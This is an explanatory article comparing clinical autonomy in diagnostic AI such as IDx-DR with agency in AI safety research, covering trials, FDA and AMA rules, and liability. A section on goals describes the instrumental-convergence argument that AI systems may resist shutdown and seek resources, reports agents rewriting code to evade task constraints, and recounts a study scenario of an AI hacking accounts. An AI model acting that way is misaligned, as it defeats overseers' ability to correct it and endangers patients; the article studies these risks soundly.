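# Autonomous diagnostic AI in medicine and agency in AI safety

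## Two meanings of "autonomous"

Autonomous diagnostic AI is software that examines medical data, usually an image, and gives a result that a clinic can act on without a clinician checking it first. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first such system, IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the retina that can lead to blindness. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs both eyes, and seconds later the program returns one of two results. A positive result comes with the instruction "refer to an eye care professional" and a negative one with "rescreen in 12 months", according to the American College of Physicians (ACP) notice *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018).

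In medicine, IDx-DR counts as autonomous because no eye specialist has to look at the photographs. AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions because of their likely outcomes. IDx-DR is hardly an agent by that standard, because it sorts photographs without planning what should happen to the patient.

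Clinical autonomy, the medical sense, means that a clinic uses the system's result without a clinician first reviewing the image or the result. Agency, the safety sense, comes in degrees and depends on how the system selects what to do. A system can have a lot of one and almost none of the other.

### What a classifier does

IDx-DR is a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Its input is four photographs, two of each eye. The labels are "more than mild" retinopathy detected and not detected, and the program can also report that the photographs are too poor to use. Classifiers of this kind usually compute a score that rises with the signs of disease in the image, and they give the positive label when the score reaches a set value, called the operating threshold.

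Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of about 87%, and cleared 556 of 621 people without it, a specificity of about 90%. A lower threshold would catch more disease but raise more false alarms, so whoever sets the threshold is deciding which error matters more. People made that decision for IDx-DR before the trial began.

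The version in the trial was also a locked algorithm, meaning that its parameters, the numbers set during training, did not change while it was in use. A locked algorithm gives the same answer to the same photographs however many patients it has examined in between.

### From marking an image to reporting alone

With most AI for medical imaging, a clinician still reads the images. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) sorts 104 such products that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023 into roughly ordered categories, based on where they fit into the clinician's work.

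Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks regions of an image that may be abnormal, such as a possible nodule on a chest X-ray. Under the US federal rule (eCFR), this software is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) software grades how suspicious a finding is, for example by giving a breast lesion a score. Under the rule for software that grades suspicion of cancer, the clinical user still makes the diagnosis and decides on care. CADe/x software both detects and grades findings.

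Triage software looks for urgent problems in scans, such as bleeding in the brain, then reorders the worklist and notifies named clinicians. Under the federal rule, the software may not point to a place in the image or remove a case from the reading queue. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for these devices adds that they provide no information from the image analysis beyond the triage and the notification. If the software misses a bleed, a radiologist still reads the scan, though perhaps later than the patient needed.

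McNamara and colleagues found that 59% of the products were for triage and 19% were for computer-aided detection (CADe). The most autonomous software interprets the exam without clinician review, and by October 2023 its only use was retinopathy screening.

The ladder ranks programs by what people do with their output, not by how sophisticated they are. A triage program's core output is a yes or no for each case, and so is IDx-DR's. But a radiologist reads every scan that goes through triage, whereas a patient whom IDx-DR clears may go home without any specialist having seen the photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues include this difference in their definition of autonomy: "a use case that removes the requirement for review by human experts". On that definition, autonomy depends on how a clinic uses the program. If an ophthalmologist began checking every result, the program would no longer be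 clinically autonomous, even though its code had not changed.

The FDA's rule for retinal screening software, available in the eCFR, does not contain the word "autonomous". It refers instead to "an adaptive algorithm", which is odd because the version of IDx-DR used in the trial was locked. The rule also requires manufacturers to warn users that the device only gives a screening diagnosis and does not treat the disease, and that patients need to be advised to get follow-up care.

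### The American Medical Association's taxonomy

The fullest official account of clinical autonomy in the United States is in Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set that American doctors use to bill insurers. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes it, and its Appendix S classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Only one AI code existed when the CPT editorial panel took up the taxonomy in 2021. The panel has since accepted 43 for code years 2021 through 2028, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

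Under the older wording in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), assistive software detects clinically relevant data without analyzing it. Augmentative software analyzes or quantifies data, such as by estimating blood flow in the coronary arteries. Both need a physician or another qualified professional to interpret the output and write the report. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches clinically meaningful conclusions with no physician involved at the time. The manual's example is retinal imaging.

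The panel accepted a revision of AMA's *CPT Appendix S* in May 2026. Under the new text, software is assistive if it neither derives a parameter, such as a score or a class, nor draws a conclusion. It is augmentative if it derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input but does not make an independent interpretation. Autonomous software both derives the parameter and draws a conclusion by itself. The revision keeps the three levels within the autonomous category but rewords them.

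| Level | Older wording (CPT 2025) | Wording accepted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | The software draws conclusions and offers options for diagnosis or management. A physician can contest them and must act to carry them out. | The software recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific intervention. A physician uses judgment to implement or reject it. |
| II | The software initiates diagnosis or management, with an alert or a chance to override. A physician may have to act to carry it out. | The software recommends management. A physician must have a reasonable opportunity to stop the impending action before it happens. |
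| III | The software initiates management. A physician has to take the initiative to contest it. | The software starts management actions automatically, and they continue unless a physician intervenes. A physician must oversee and review its performance. |

The biggest change is at Level III, where the older wording allowed the physician to object and the new wording adds a continuing duty to monitor whether treatment is meeting its goals. A smaller change shows that the boundaries were unsettled. In 2025 a "likelihood" of disease could count as an autonomous conclusion, but the new text lists "likelihood of" among the phrases typical of assistive software.

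Level I in Appendix S may surprise readers from AI safety, since nothing happens at that level until a physician agrees. IDx-DR appears to fit there because it recommends a referral, which somebody at the clinic then has to make. The new text also limits the words "automated" and "automatically" to the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. Level III is much closer to action in the ordinary sense, but it is distinguished by who can stop the treatment and when. A program that followed one fixed rule, giving a drug whenever a reading crossed a threshold, could qualify.

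The AMA does not define "AI" because, in its view, the term is neither necessary nor sufficient to describe the clinical use of any product. The panel classifies the output and its role in care, whether the software is a neural network or a set of hand-written rules.

### Autonomy in the EU's AI Act and at the FDA

The European Union, by contrast, defined AI and made autonomy part of the definition. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without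 human intervention.

This requirement is easy to meet. A CADe program that marks nodules for a radiologist works out its marks without help, so it has some autonomy under the Act, although the AMA would not classify it as autonomous. Adaptation is optional under the definition, so locked programs qualify too. The Act also mentions objectives, but in a much weaker sense than the goals that concern safety researchers. A classifier trained to match expert labels has an objective in this sense, even though it need not choose any action to reach an outcome.

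The FDA has recently begun to think of autonomy as a scale that ends in action. In August 2026, it asked for public comment on medical devices that use generative AI, including questions about agentic systems. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, outlines a risk framework with two axes. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, the first axis runs from information that directs nobody, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The second axis is the harm that could follow from a wrong output, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy, but unlike the imaging ladder, its first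 axis takes into account what a device does as well as who reads its report.

### Agency in AI safety research

Safety researchers have mostly given up on a yes-or-no definition of an agent. An early and influential attempt at a graded one came from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

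- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

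Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, including deciding which papers matter.

Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, which in their scheme corresponds most closely to directness of impact. They note that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. They call such robots autonomous but deny that they have agency. A retinal screening program is similar, though it does not even move anything. *The AI Agent Index*, a 2025 survey of deployed agents, keeps the same four characteristics. It also contrasts chatbots, which often do harm through people who act on their outputs, with agents, which can do harm directly, for instance by hacking a website.

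*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives a more detailed scheme. It compares seven definitions of AI agents from computer science, extracts four dimensions, and grades each from 0 to 5.

Autonomy, the first dimension, is the capacity to act without external direction or control. At level 1 a system carries out a single automated task, and at level 5 it performs all tasks without oversight. Doctors call IDx-DR autonomous without qualification, but it would probably be at level 1, near the bottom of this scale for agents, because the scale also measures how much of the work a system does.

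The second dimension, efficacy, is a system's ability to affect its environment. It combines the strength of those effects with the kind of environment the system works in. A system with a narrow set of actions scores 2 if it affects the world through people and 3 if it acts on physical things directly. In one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples, software that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review has far less efficacy than software that administers treatment through connected devices.

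Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, to pursuing a single goal directly, to breaking a goal into subgoals and balancing them against one another, to generating new goals independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state that something that pursues no goal is not an agent. Generality, the last dimension, is the range of tasks a system can handle, from one specific task to everything a human mind can do.

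The four scores together make up a system's agentic profile, which can be uneven. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it can only change a game. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity but 2 for generality, because it only drives. IDx-DR would score low on generality and, on most readings, zero on goal complexity, and that zero would mean it is not an agent. The scheme's weak point is that it has no test for distinguishing a system with a minimal goal from a system with none. Other researchers have proposed formal tests of agency to fill that gap.

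The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gives autonomy another meaning. As Chan and colleagues quote it, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. IDx-DR has very little autonomy in this sense, partly because its algorithm is locked and learns nothing once it is in use. The lock also makes its trial results a fair guide to its later behavior.

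### Why goals worry researchers

Safety researchers put so much weight on goals because of an argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, if the system is good enough at working out consequences. This holds even if nobody gave it a wish for power or survival. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both consider a system that picks its actions by how much they advance some goal, such as winning at chess or keeping a hospital's waiting times short. Money, computing power and access to other systems will usually help with that goal. A system that somebody has switched off can no longer advance its goal, and one that somebody has reprogrammed may advance a different goal.

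Researchers call these intermediate aims instrumental goals, and they call the claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals instrumental convergence. The claim has some mathematical support. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in decision problems with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open. An agent that is switched off loses nearly all of its options.

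There is reason for caution here, because the theorem concerns perfectly optimal strategies and trained AI systems are not optimal. Whether a system pursues a goal strongly enough for the argument to apply depends on the system, and researchers disagree about how often this happens. The argument also requires a system that can choose among many actions and take later consequences into account when choosing. Milder versions of the problem have already appeared, however. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) cites reports of AI agents that rewrote code to get around the constraints on a task, and warns that shortcuts of this kind would endanger patients.

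None of this applies to IDx-DR. It can only output a few fixed messages, none of which could gain it resources or keep it running. Its wrong answers can do harm, as when it misses disease in someone who then loses their sight. More testing and a better threshold would address such errors, but they would do much less about a system whose goal gave it reasons to resist correction.

### Where the two words run together

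Research papers do not always distinguish agency from autonomy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of how scholars define agentic AI, has a category named "autonomous goal-pursuit", which combines the two.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) write that they use the terms autonomy and agency "almost interchangeably", though they do not regard them as synonyms. Their experiments asked people to judge a fictional bank hacking that involved a human user and an AI. They use the terms this way because autonomy was the only component of agency they varied, so the two always increased together.

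In one experiment, the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, told it only to make money, or gave it no such instruction. In the last version, the AI chose both the goal and the means after inferring that money would increase its influence in society, which illustrates the instrumental argument. When the user specified the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62 on a 100-point scale. When the AI chose the means, they rated the AI higher, with about 80 for the AI and 51 for the user. Letting the AI choose the goal as well did not significantly change its rating.

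The loose usage does little harm here, because "autonomy" in these stories already includes choosing means and goals, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to a retinal screening program, where autonomy includes neither. Ranisch and Salloch, who write about medicine, note that the field has no uniform terminology and treat autonomy and agency as separate concepts. They define autonomy, borrowing from another research team, as "the ability to function with minimal or no human intervention after deployment". IDx-DR comes close to meeting this definition, since it needs a person only to take the photographs. In their account, agency also requires goal-directed action.

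## Diabetic retinopathy screening without an eye specialist

A typical patient for IDx-DR has diabetes, sees well, and is at a primary care clinic for a routine visit. The FDA authorized the program for people aged 22 and over who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The trial behind that decision excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or lasting vision loss. IDx, which developed the program, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells it as LumineticsCore.

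### From the photograph to the referral

Somebody first has to notice that the patient is due for an eye exam. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023) describes how four US health systems did this. Some searched their records and phoned patients in advance, and others reviewed the day's appointments at a morning staff meeting. Goldstein and colleagues all work for Digital Diagnostics.

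A nurse or medical assistant then takes the four photographs, two of each eye, with a desktop retinal camera. One is centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. In the trial, the operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

Software on the clinic's computer sends the four photographs to a server, where the first of two algorithms checks whether they show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, color and exposure are good enough. If they fail, the operator gets feedback on the problem and tries again. After three failures, the program recommends eye drops to widen the pupils. Abràmoff and colleagues report that about 65% of the trial's participants needed only one set of photographs, and about 24% needed drops.

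The second algorithm makes the diagnosis in two stages. First, separate detectors find lesions typical of retinopathy, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the capillaries, usually the earliest visible sign), hemorrhages, and exudates (deposits that leak from damaged vessels). Most of the detectors are neural networks trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. A separately trained program then combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient.

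Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design lowers the risk of racial bias because a hemorrhage is a sign of retinopathy regardless of the patient's ancestry. They found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy in their trial, but with only 198 cases of disease, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

A result of "detected" means more than mild disease. The trial defined this as level 35 or higher on the standard research scale for retinopathy, or macular edema (a swelling of the central retina), in at least one eye. A patient with mild retinopathy gets the same "not detected" result as a patient with none. The third possible result is "insufficient quality". Of the 33 people in the trial who got it, 10 had more than mild disease. The FDA's warnings, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* entry, advise that a patient who still has no result after eye drops should see an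 eye care provider.

People do everything else. According to the same warnings, physicians should review the results and advise patients about referrals. This review is much weaker than a second reading, since many primary care doctors are not comfortable judging a retina themselves and simply act on the result. In the four health systems that Goldstein and colleagues studied, staff booked the follow-up appointment before a patient with a positive result went home. Three of the four had no eye specialists of their own and had to make arrangements with outside ones. The specialist examines the patient and gives any treatment.

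The main difference for patients is time. Joseph Smith, who has type 2 diabetes, told KFF Health News about taking a bus to a specialist, having his eyes dilated and waiting a week for the results. "Now, it takes minutes," he said.

### The trial behind the 2018 authorization

IDx's trial enrolled 900 people at 10 US primary care sites between January and July 2017. After clinic staff had used IDx-DR, a certified photographer dilated each participant's pupils, took wider, stereoscopic photographs with a different camera, and made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows the retina's thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades images for many eye-treatment trials, then graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing IDx-DR's results. Their grades were the reference standard, meaning they were assumed to be correct.

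The analysis covered 819 people. It excluded eight who had not completed the procedures, 40 who had no completed grade from the reading center, and 33 whose photographs IDx-DR rejected.

The main results were a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). These differ slightly from percentages calculated from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model, which adjusts specificity for a change in recruitment. Partway through the trial, the investigators began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases of disease.

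The program's estimated sensitivity and specificity exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5%, as Abràmoff and colleagues write, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity under 75% and a specificity under 77.5%.

Missing grades could also have made IDx-DR look better than it was. To check, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that it was wrong about all 40 people without a grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, but both still passed the formal test.

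The program did best on the most serious disease. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed that their sight was at risk, and nearly all of the 25 people it missed had the lowest level that counted as disease. It did somewhat worse on swelling that only the OCT scan could show well, missing 3 of the 19 people with edema at the center of the retina.

The test has a sensitivity of 87% and nobody checks its results, but eye specialists miss disease too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same scale. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough.

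IDx funded the trial and is listed among the authors' affiliations. A contract research organization managed the data, and another outside firm locked the software and denied IDx access to it until the data were final. These safeguards make it hard to tamper with the results, but they don't replace a trial run by people with no stake in the outcome.

### How the score changes with the test

A later trial shows how much sensitivity depends on the reference standard. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested a version of the program adapted to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. The program caught 79.6% of the diseased eyes when the reading center graded its own full set of images, and 97.3% when the same readers graded only the handheld pictures.

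The handheld version missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mostly because the damage lay outside the picture. Human readers given the same pictures missed those 14 and nine more. Measured per patient, sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity 82.2%, both lower than in the 2018 trial. The same program was compared against two standards, and the second could not count disease outside the picture because it relied on readers who saw only the same images. Developers often test medical AI against experts in this way, so the choice of standard matters when comparing products. Some of the study's authors were affiliated with Digital Diagnostics or the camera's maker.

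The least favorable results come from a German diabetes hospital. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), who list no affiliation with the company in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the program on 875 inpatients without using eye drops or retaking photographs that the program had rejected. Only 63.4% of the patients got a result. In 10.5% of cases the staff could not get a full set of photographs, and in 26.1% the program could not analyze them. With practice, one medical student's share of unusable sets fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth.

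The version used in Germany graded disease as none, mild, moderate or severe. Among patients with a result, it gave a higher grade than the examining ophthalmologist in 41.0% of cases and a lower one in 4.8%. Some of the higher grades may have been correct, given how much disease ophthalmologists missed in the studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite. But when ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, the program's grade was still higher in 43.6% of cases, so the examination method alone does not explain the gap. The study's conditions were less favorable than those in the American instructions, which allow both retaking photographs and using drops to dilate the pupils. A clinic that skips these steps should expect to get no result for many patients.

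### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

Two other companies have since put autonomous retinopathy programs on the US market. The FDA cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in 2020. In its main trial, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026). AEYE Health's AEYE-DS got its first clearance in November 2022, according to Innolitics. It needs only one photograph of each eye.

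The full results for AEYE-DS appeared in August 2026 in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include AEYE Health staff. The paper reports three studies with a reference standard much like the one in the IDx-DR trial.

| Study | Camera | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of positive results that were correct |
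|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Desktop | 517 | 93% | 91% | 60% |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 317, all from AEYE-1 | 92% | 94% | 68% |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 362 | 93% | 89% | 53% |

Fewer than 900 different people took part. The paper's title refers to "over 1,200 patients" because that total counts the people in AEYE-2 twice. Few of the participants had the disease. The percentages for AEYE-1 imply that 57 people in the analysis had it and that the program flagged 53 of them.

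The evidence is weak for Dvey-Aharon and colleagues' claim that AEYE-DS is more accurate than IDx-DR on the same desktop camera. AEYE-1's confidence interval for sensitivity, 83% to 97%, overlaps most of IDx-DR's, and the two trials recruited different patients. The paper also describes EyeArt's diagnostic profile as very similar to IDx-DR's, although EyeArt's reported sensitivity of 96% is higher than that of AEYE-DS. AEYE-DS has a clearer advantage in getting usable photographs. More than 99% of participants got a result, and only about one in ten needed dilating drops.

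Ranking the programs fairly would require testing them on the same patients, preferably with someone other than the developers running the test. Researchers did this in 2021 for seven screening algorithms, and only one matched human screeners, according to the University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*.

### What a positive result is worth

A clinic also needs to know how many of the patients it refers will turn out to have the disease. This share is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is as well as on the test:

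positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with AEYE-DS, and accuracy and prevalence are the same as in AEYE-1. At a prevalence of 12.3%, 123 patients have more than mild retinopathy. With a sensitivity of 92.98%, the program flags about 114 of them and misses 9. With a specificity of 91.36%, it also wrongly flags about 76 of the other 877 patients. The clinic therefore refers about 190 patients, of whom about 60% have more than mild retinopathy.

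The same program gives very different results in other populations:

| Prevalence | Cases found per 1,000 | Cases missed | False referrals | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 4 | 82 | 36% |
| 12.3% | 114 | 9 | 76 | 60% |
| 24% | 223 | 17 | 66 | 77% |

The IDx-DR trial had a positive predictive value of 73%, even with a slightly less accurate program, because about 24% of the people in its analysis had the disease. That share was partly due to the effort to recruit people at higher risk. If 12.3% had had the disease, IDx-DR's headline sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 57%.

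A false referral does little harm to the patient, who gets an eye exam that guidelines recommend every year anyway. It takes up a specialist's time, but 190 exams are far fewer than the 1,000 the clinic would need if every patient saw a specialist.

The nine missed patients are a bigger worry. In its decision summary, the FDA accepts the risk partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and later screenings give more chances to find it. But repeating the test soon afterwards would probably not help much. In a separate study for the FDA, staff put 24 people through the whole IDx-DR procedure ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time the system produced one. A consistent program tends to repeat its mistakes, so a later screening would catch a missed case mainly because the disease had become worse.

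### The FDA's device class

No similar device was on the market when IDx applied, so the FDA used its De Novo process, which creates a new device class for a new kind of product. Later companies can then enter the class by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already in it. The class for retinal diagnostic software is 21 CFR 886.1100. It belongs to Class II, the middle of three risk levels, in which devices must meet "special controls" written for their type. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* lists them:

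- The maker must fully document the software, including its algorithms, its cybersecurity, the effect of different cameras, and what happens when a component fails.
- Clinical tests under realistic conditions must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals. They must also measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras.
- The maker must provide training in how to take good photographs and test whether the training works.
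- The maker must have a protocol that describes how large a change to the device's specifications could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- The labeling must explain how to use the device, summarize its trial results, and warn against using it to screen for other diseases.

The rule sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity and names no reference standard. A device's place in the class therefore shows that the FDA accepted its evidence, but a buyer still has to look up how accurate the device is and what standard it was measured against.

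The rule does not define "an adaptive algorithm". In technical usage, the term usually means an algorithm that keeps learning from new data, which is hard to reconcile with the locked version used in the trial.

"Adaptive" most likely refers to changes that the company makes between versions, which would let the algorithm stay locked in the clinic. According to the FDA's decision summary, IDx planned to improve the algorithm over time and supplied a protocol for doing so. If a change is large enough to affect safety or effectiveness significantly, the company has to apply to the FDA again before selling the new version. Consistent with this reading, the company obtained a further clearance in June 2021, which relied on the original trial, according to Innolitics. Version 2.3 followed in June 2022. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* entry shows that the FDA had figures comparing it with version 2.0,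 which gave slightly more patients a result (96.35% against 95.18%).

The three companies with devices in the class are Digital Diagnostics, Eyenuk and AEYE Health. The FDA's *TPLC* page, which tracks devices after they reach the market, lists only one adverse event report, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised eye pressure, with no cause given. Having only one report is weak evidence of safety, because a clinic will usually learn of a missed case only if a specialist later examines the patient.

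### Who is liable for a missed case

When an ophthalmologist misreads a photograph, the patient can blame the ophthalmologist. When IDx-DR misreads one, the primary care doctor who ordered the test has not judged the image and may not know how to, and no eye specialist has seen the patient. That leaves the manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, which has accepted responsibility. Goldstein and colleagues write that its service "assumes liability arising from system failure or misdiagnosis".

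Hanhart and colleagues call this arrangement innovative but exceptional. Most AI vendors disclaim liability in their contracts and leave it with physicians, who can become what some scholars call "liability sinks", held responsible for decisions they have little control over. The case for making the manufacturer liable is strongest when the software is autonomous. A radiologist using software that marks suspicious spots can look at the scan and disagree, but a family doctor with an IDx-DR result has nothing comparable to check.

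A contractual promise leaves some questions of liability open. The trial showed that IDx-DR misses about one case in eight even when it works as designed, and a court might have to decide whether such a miss is a misdiagnosis or an expected limit of the test. The clinic also has its own duties, and if nobody there refers a patient after the program detects disease, the manufacturer is hardly at fault. Hanhart and colleagues consider the wider question of who pays for errors unresolved. They also object that frontline clinicians and patients bear the risks of an algorithm's failure while developers and institutions get most of the gains from its use.

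### Diseases without a label

An ophthalmologist who reads a photograph for retinopathy may also notice signs of other eye diseases, but IDx-DR has no label for them. In the trial, the reading center found 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag 6 of them. It also did not flag 13 of the 26 people with drusen or related changes, which can be signs of macular degeneration. None of these 19 people would have received a referral.

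The other 18 got a positive result and would have seen a specialist, but the program's message to the clinic would have been about diabetic retinopathy.

Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of people with enlarged cups have glaucoma, so the program would have missed about 2 glaucoma cases among 819 people. They stress that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. They add that the evidence for screening is much weaker for glaucoma and macular degeneration than for diabetic retinopathy, which makes these omissions less serious than they appear.

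The FDA responded by warning that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes should see an eye care provider for that. In its summary of risks, the FDA also assumes that patients will keep seeing an eye care professional as usual. This assumption is awkward because the program is most useful to patients who don't see one. For them, the screening may be the only eye exam of the year, and some will probably take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

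### Do more people get examined?

The best argument for screening without a specialist is that so many people with diabetes never see one. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half get eye exams on the recommended schedule, and an analysis of insurance claims cited in their 2024 paper found that only 15.3% get regular exams. A test with 87% sensitivity will find more disease than a more sensitive one if enough additional patients take it.

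The ACCESS trial tested this idea in young people. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to two groups. One group had the AI exam during a diabetes clinic visit, and the other received a referral to an eye care provider and some education about why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an eye exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

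Much of that gap comes from the trial's design, because patients in the AI group had their exam on the spot and patients in the other group had to make another trip. But the program is meant to provide exams on the spot, and the trial shows that a separate appointment is a serious obstacle even after staff have explained why it is needed.

The second finding is harder to interpret. Of the 25 patients whose AI result was positive, 16 (64%) went on to see an eye care provider, which Wolf and colleagues compare with 22% in the referral group. However, the 25 had just heard that they had signs of disease, while the referral group had heard only that they should get checked. A retina specialist who reviewed the images put the program's specificity at 78.9% and its sensitivity at 100%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. The FDA has not cleared the program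 for this age group, in which the disease is less common than in adults. Abràmoff co-authored this trial too, and the paper's affiliations include Digital Diagnostics.

A trial in Rwanda was a cleaner test of whether an immediate result makes people more likely to follow up. AI screening identified 275 people who needed a referral. One group heard at once, and the other heard later, after a human had graded the images. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, 51.5% of the first group attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of the second. The difference was only just statistically significant. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,745 American adults at Johns Hopkins, found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk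 patients reaching eye care. That study was not randomized, so differences between the patients or clinics may explain part of the result.

None of these studies measured whether anyone kept their sight. That would take years of follow-up and many more patients.

### How widely clinics use it

Few patients have had an autonomous eye exam. Shah, Sokol and colleagues searched the records of about 5 million patients with diabetes at 62 US healthcare organizations for the billing code for AI eye exams. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports that 0.09% of these patients had received one. Among those who had some kind of eye imaging from 2021 onward, the share was 2.2% (3,440 of 154,136). Dvey-Aharon and colleagues cite this study when they write that IDx-DR and EyeArt account for less than 0.1% of all US screenings, but that figure is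 a share of all the patients with diabetes, most of whom had no recorded imaging.

Clinics billed for only 58 AI exams per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while use of older forms of remote imaging nearly tripled. The billing records end in December 2023 and do not represent the whole country. More than 80% of the patients who had AI exams lived in the South. Almost half were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of imaging, which is some evidence that the programs reach people who often go without eye care.

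Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system, according to Hanhart and colleagues, but clinics that have it may not use it much. The four health systems that Goldstein and colleagues followed performed a combined 89 exams a month at the start and 174 a month one year later.

The companies disagree about what holds clinics back. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, whose product needs fewer photographs, blame the older systems for taking up to 30 minutes and needing eye drops in about a quarter of patients. They write that only eye care providers can give the drops, although the IDx-DR trial used them at primary care sites. Goldstein and colleagues focus more on staff. At one health system, monthly exams rose from 8 to 95 within three months after a clinician took charge of promoting the program.

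## Normal chest X-rays and mammograms reported without a radiologist

Retinopathy software is most useful to people who would otherwise go without an eye exam. Radiologists usually already read chest X-rays and screening mammograms, and hospitals automate this work to save their time. Radiologists spend much of that time on healthy people. Breast screening programs in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram, although about 97% are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for breast screening.

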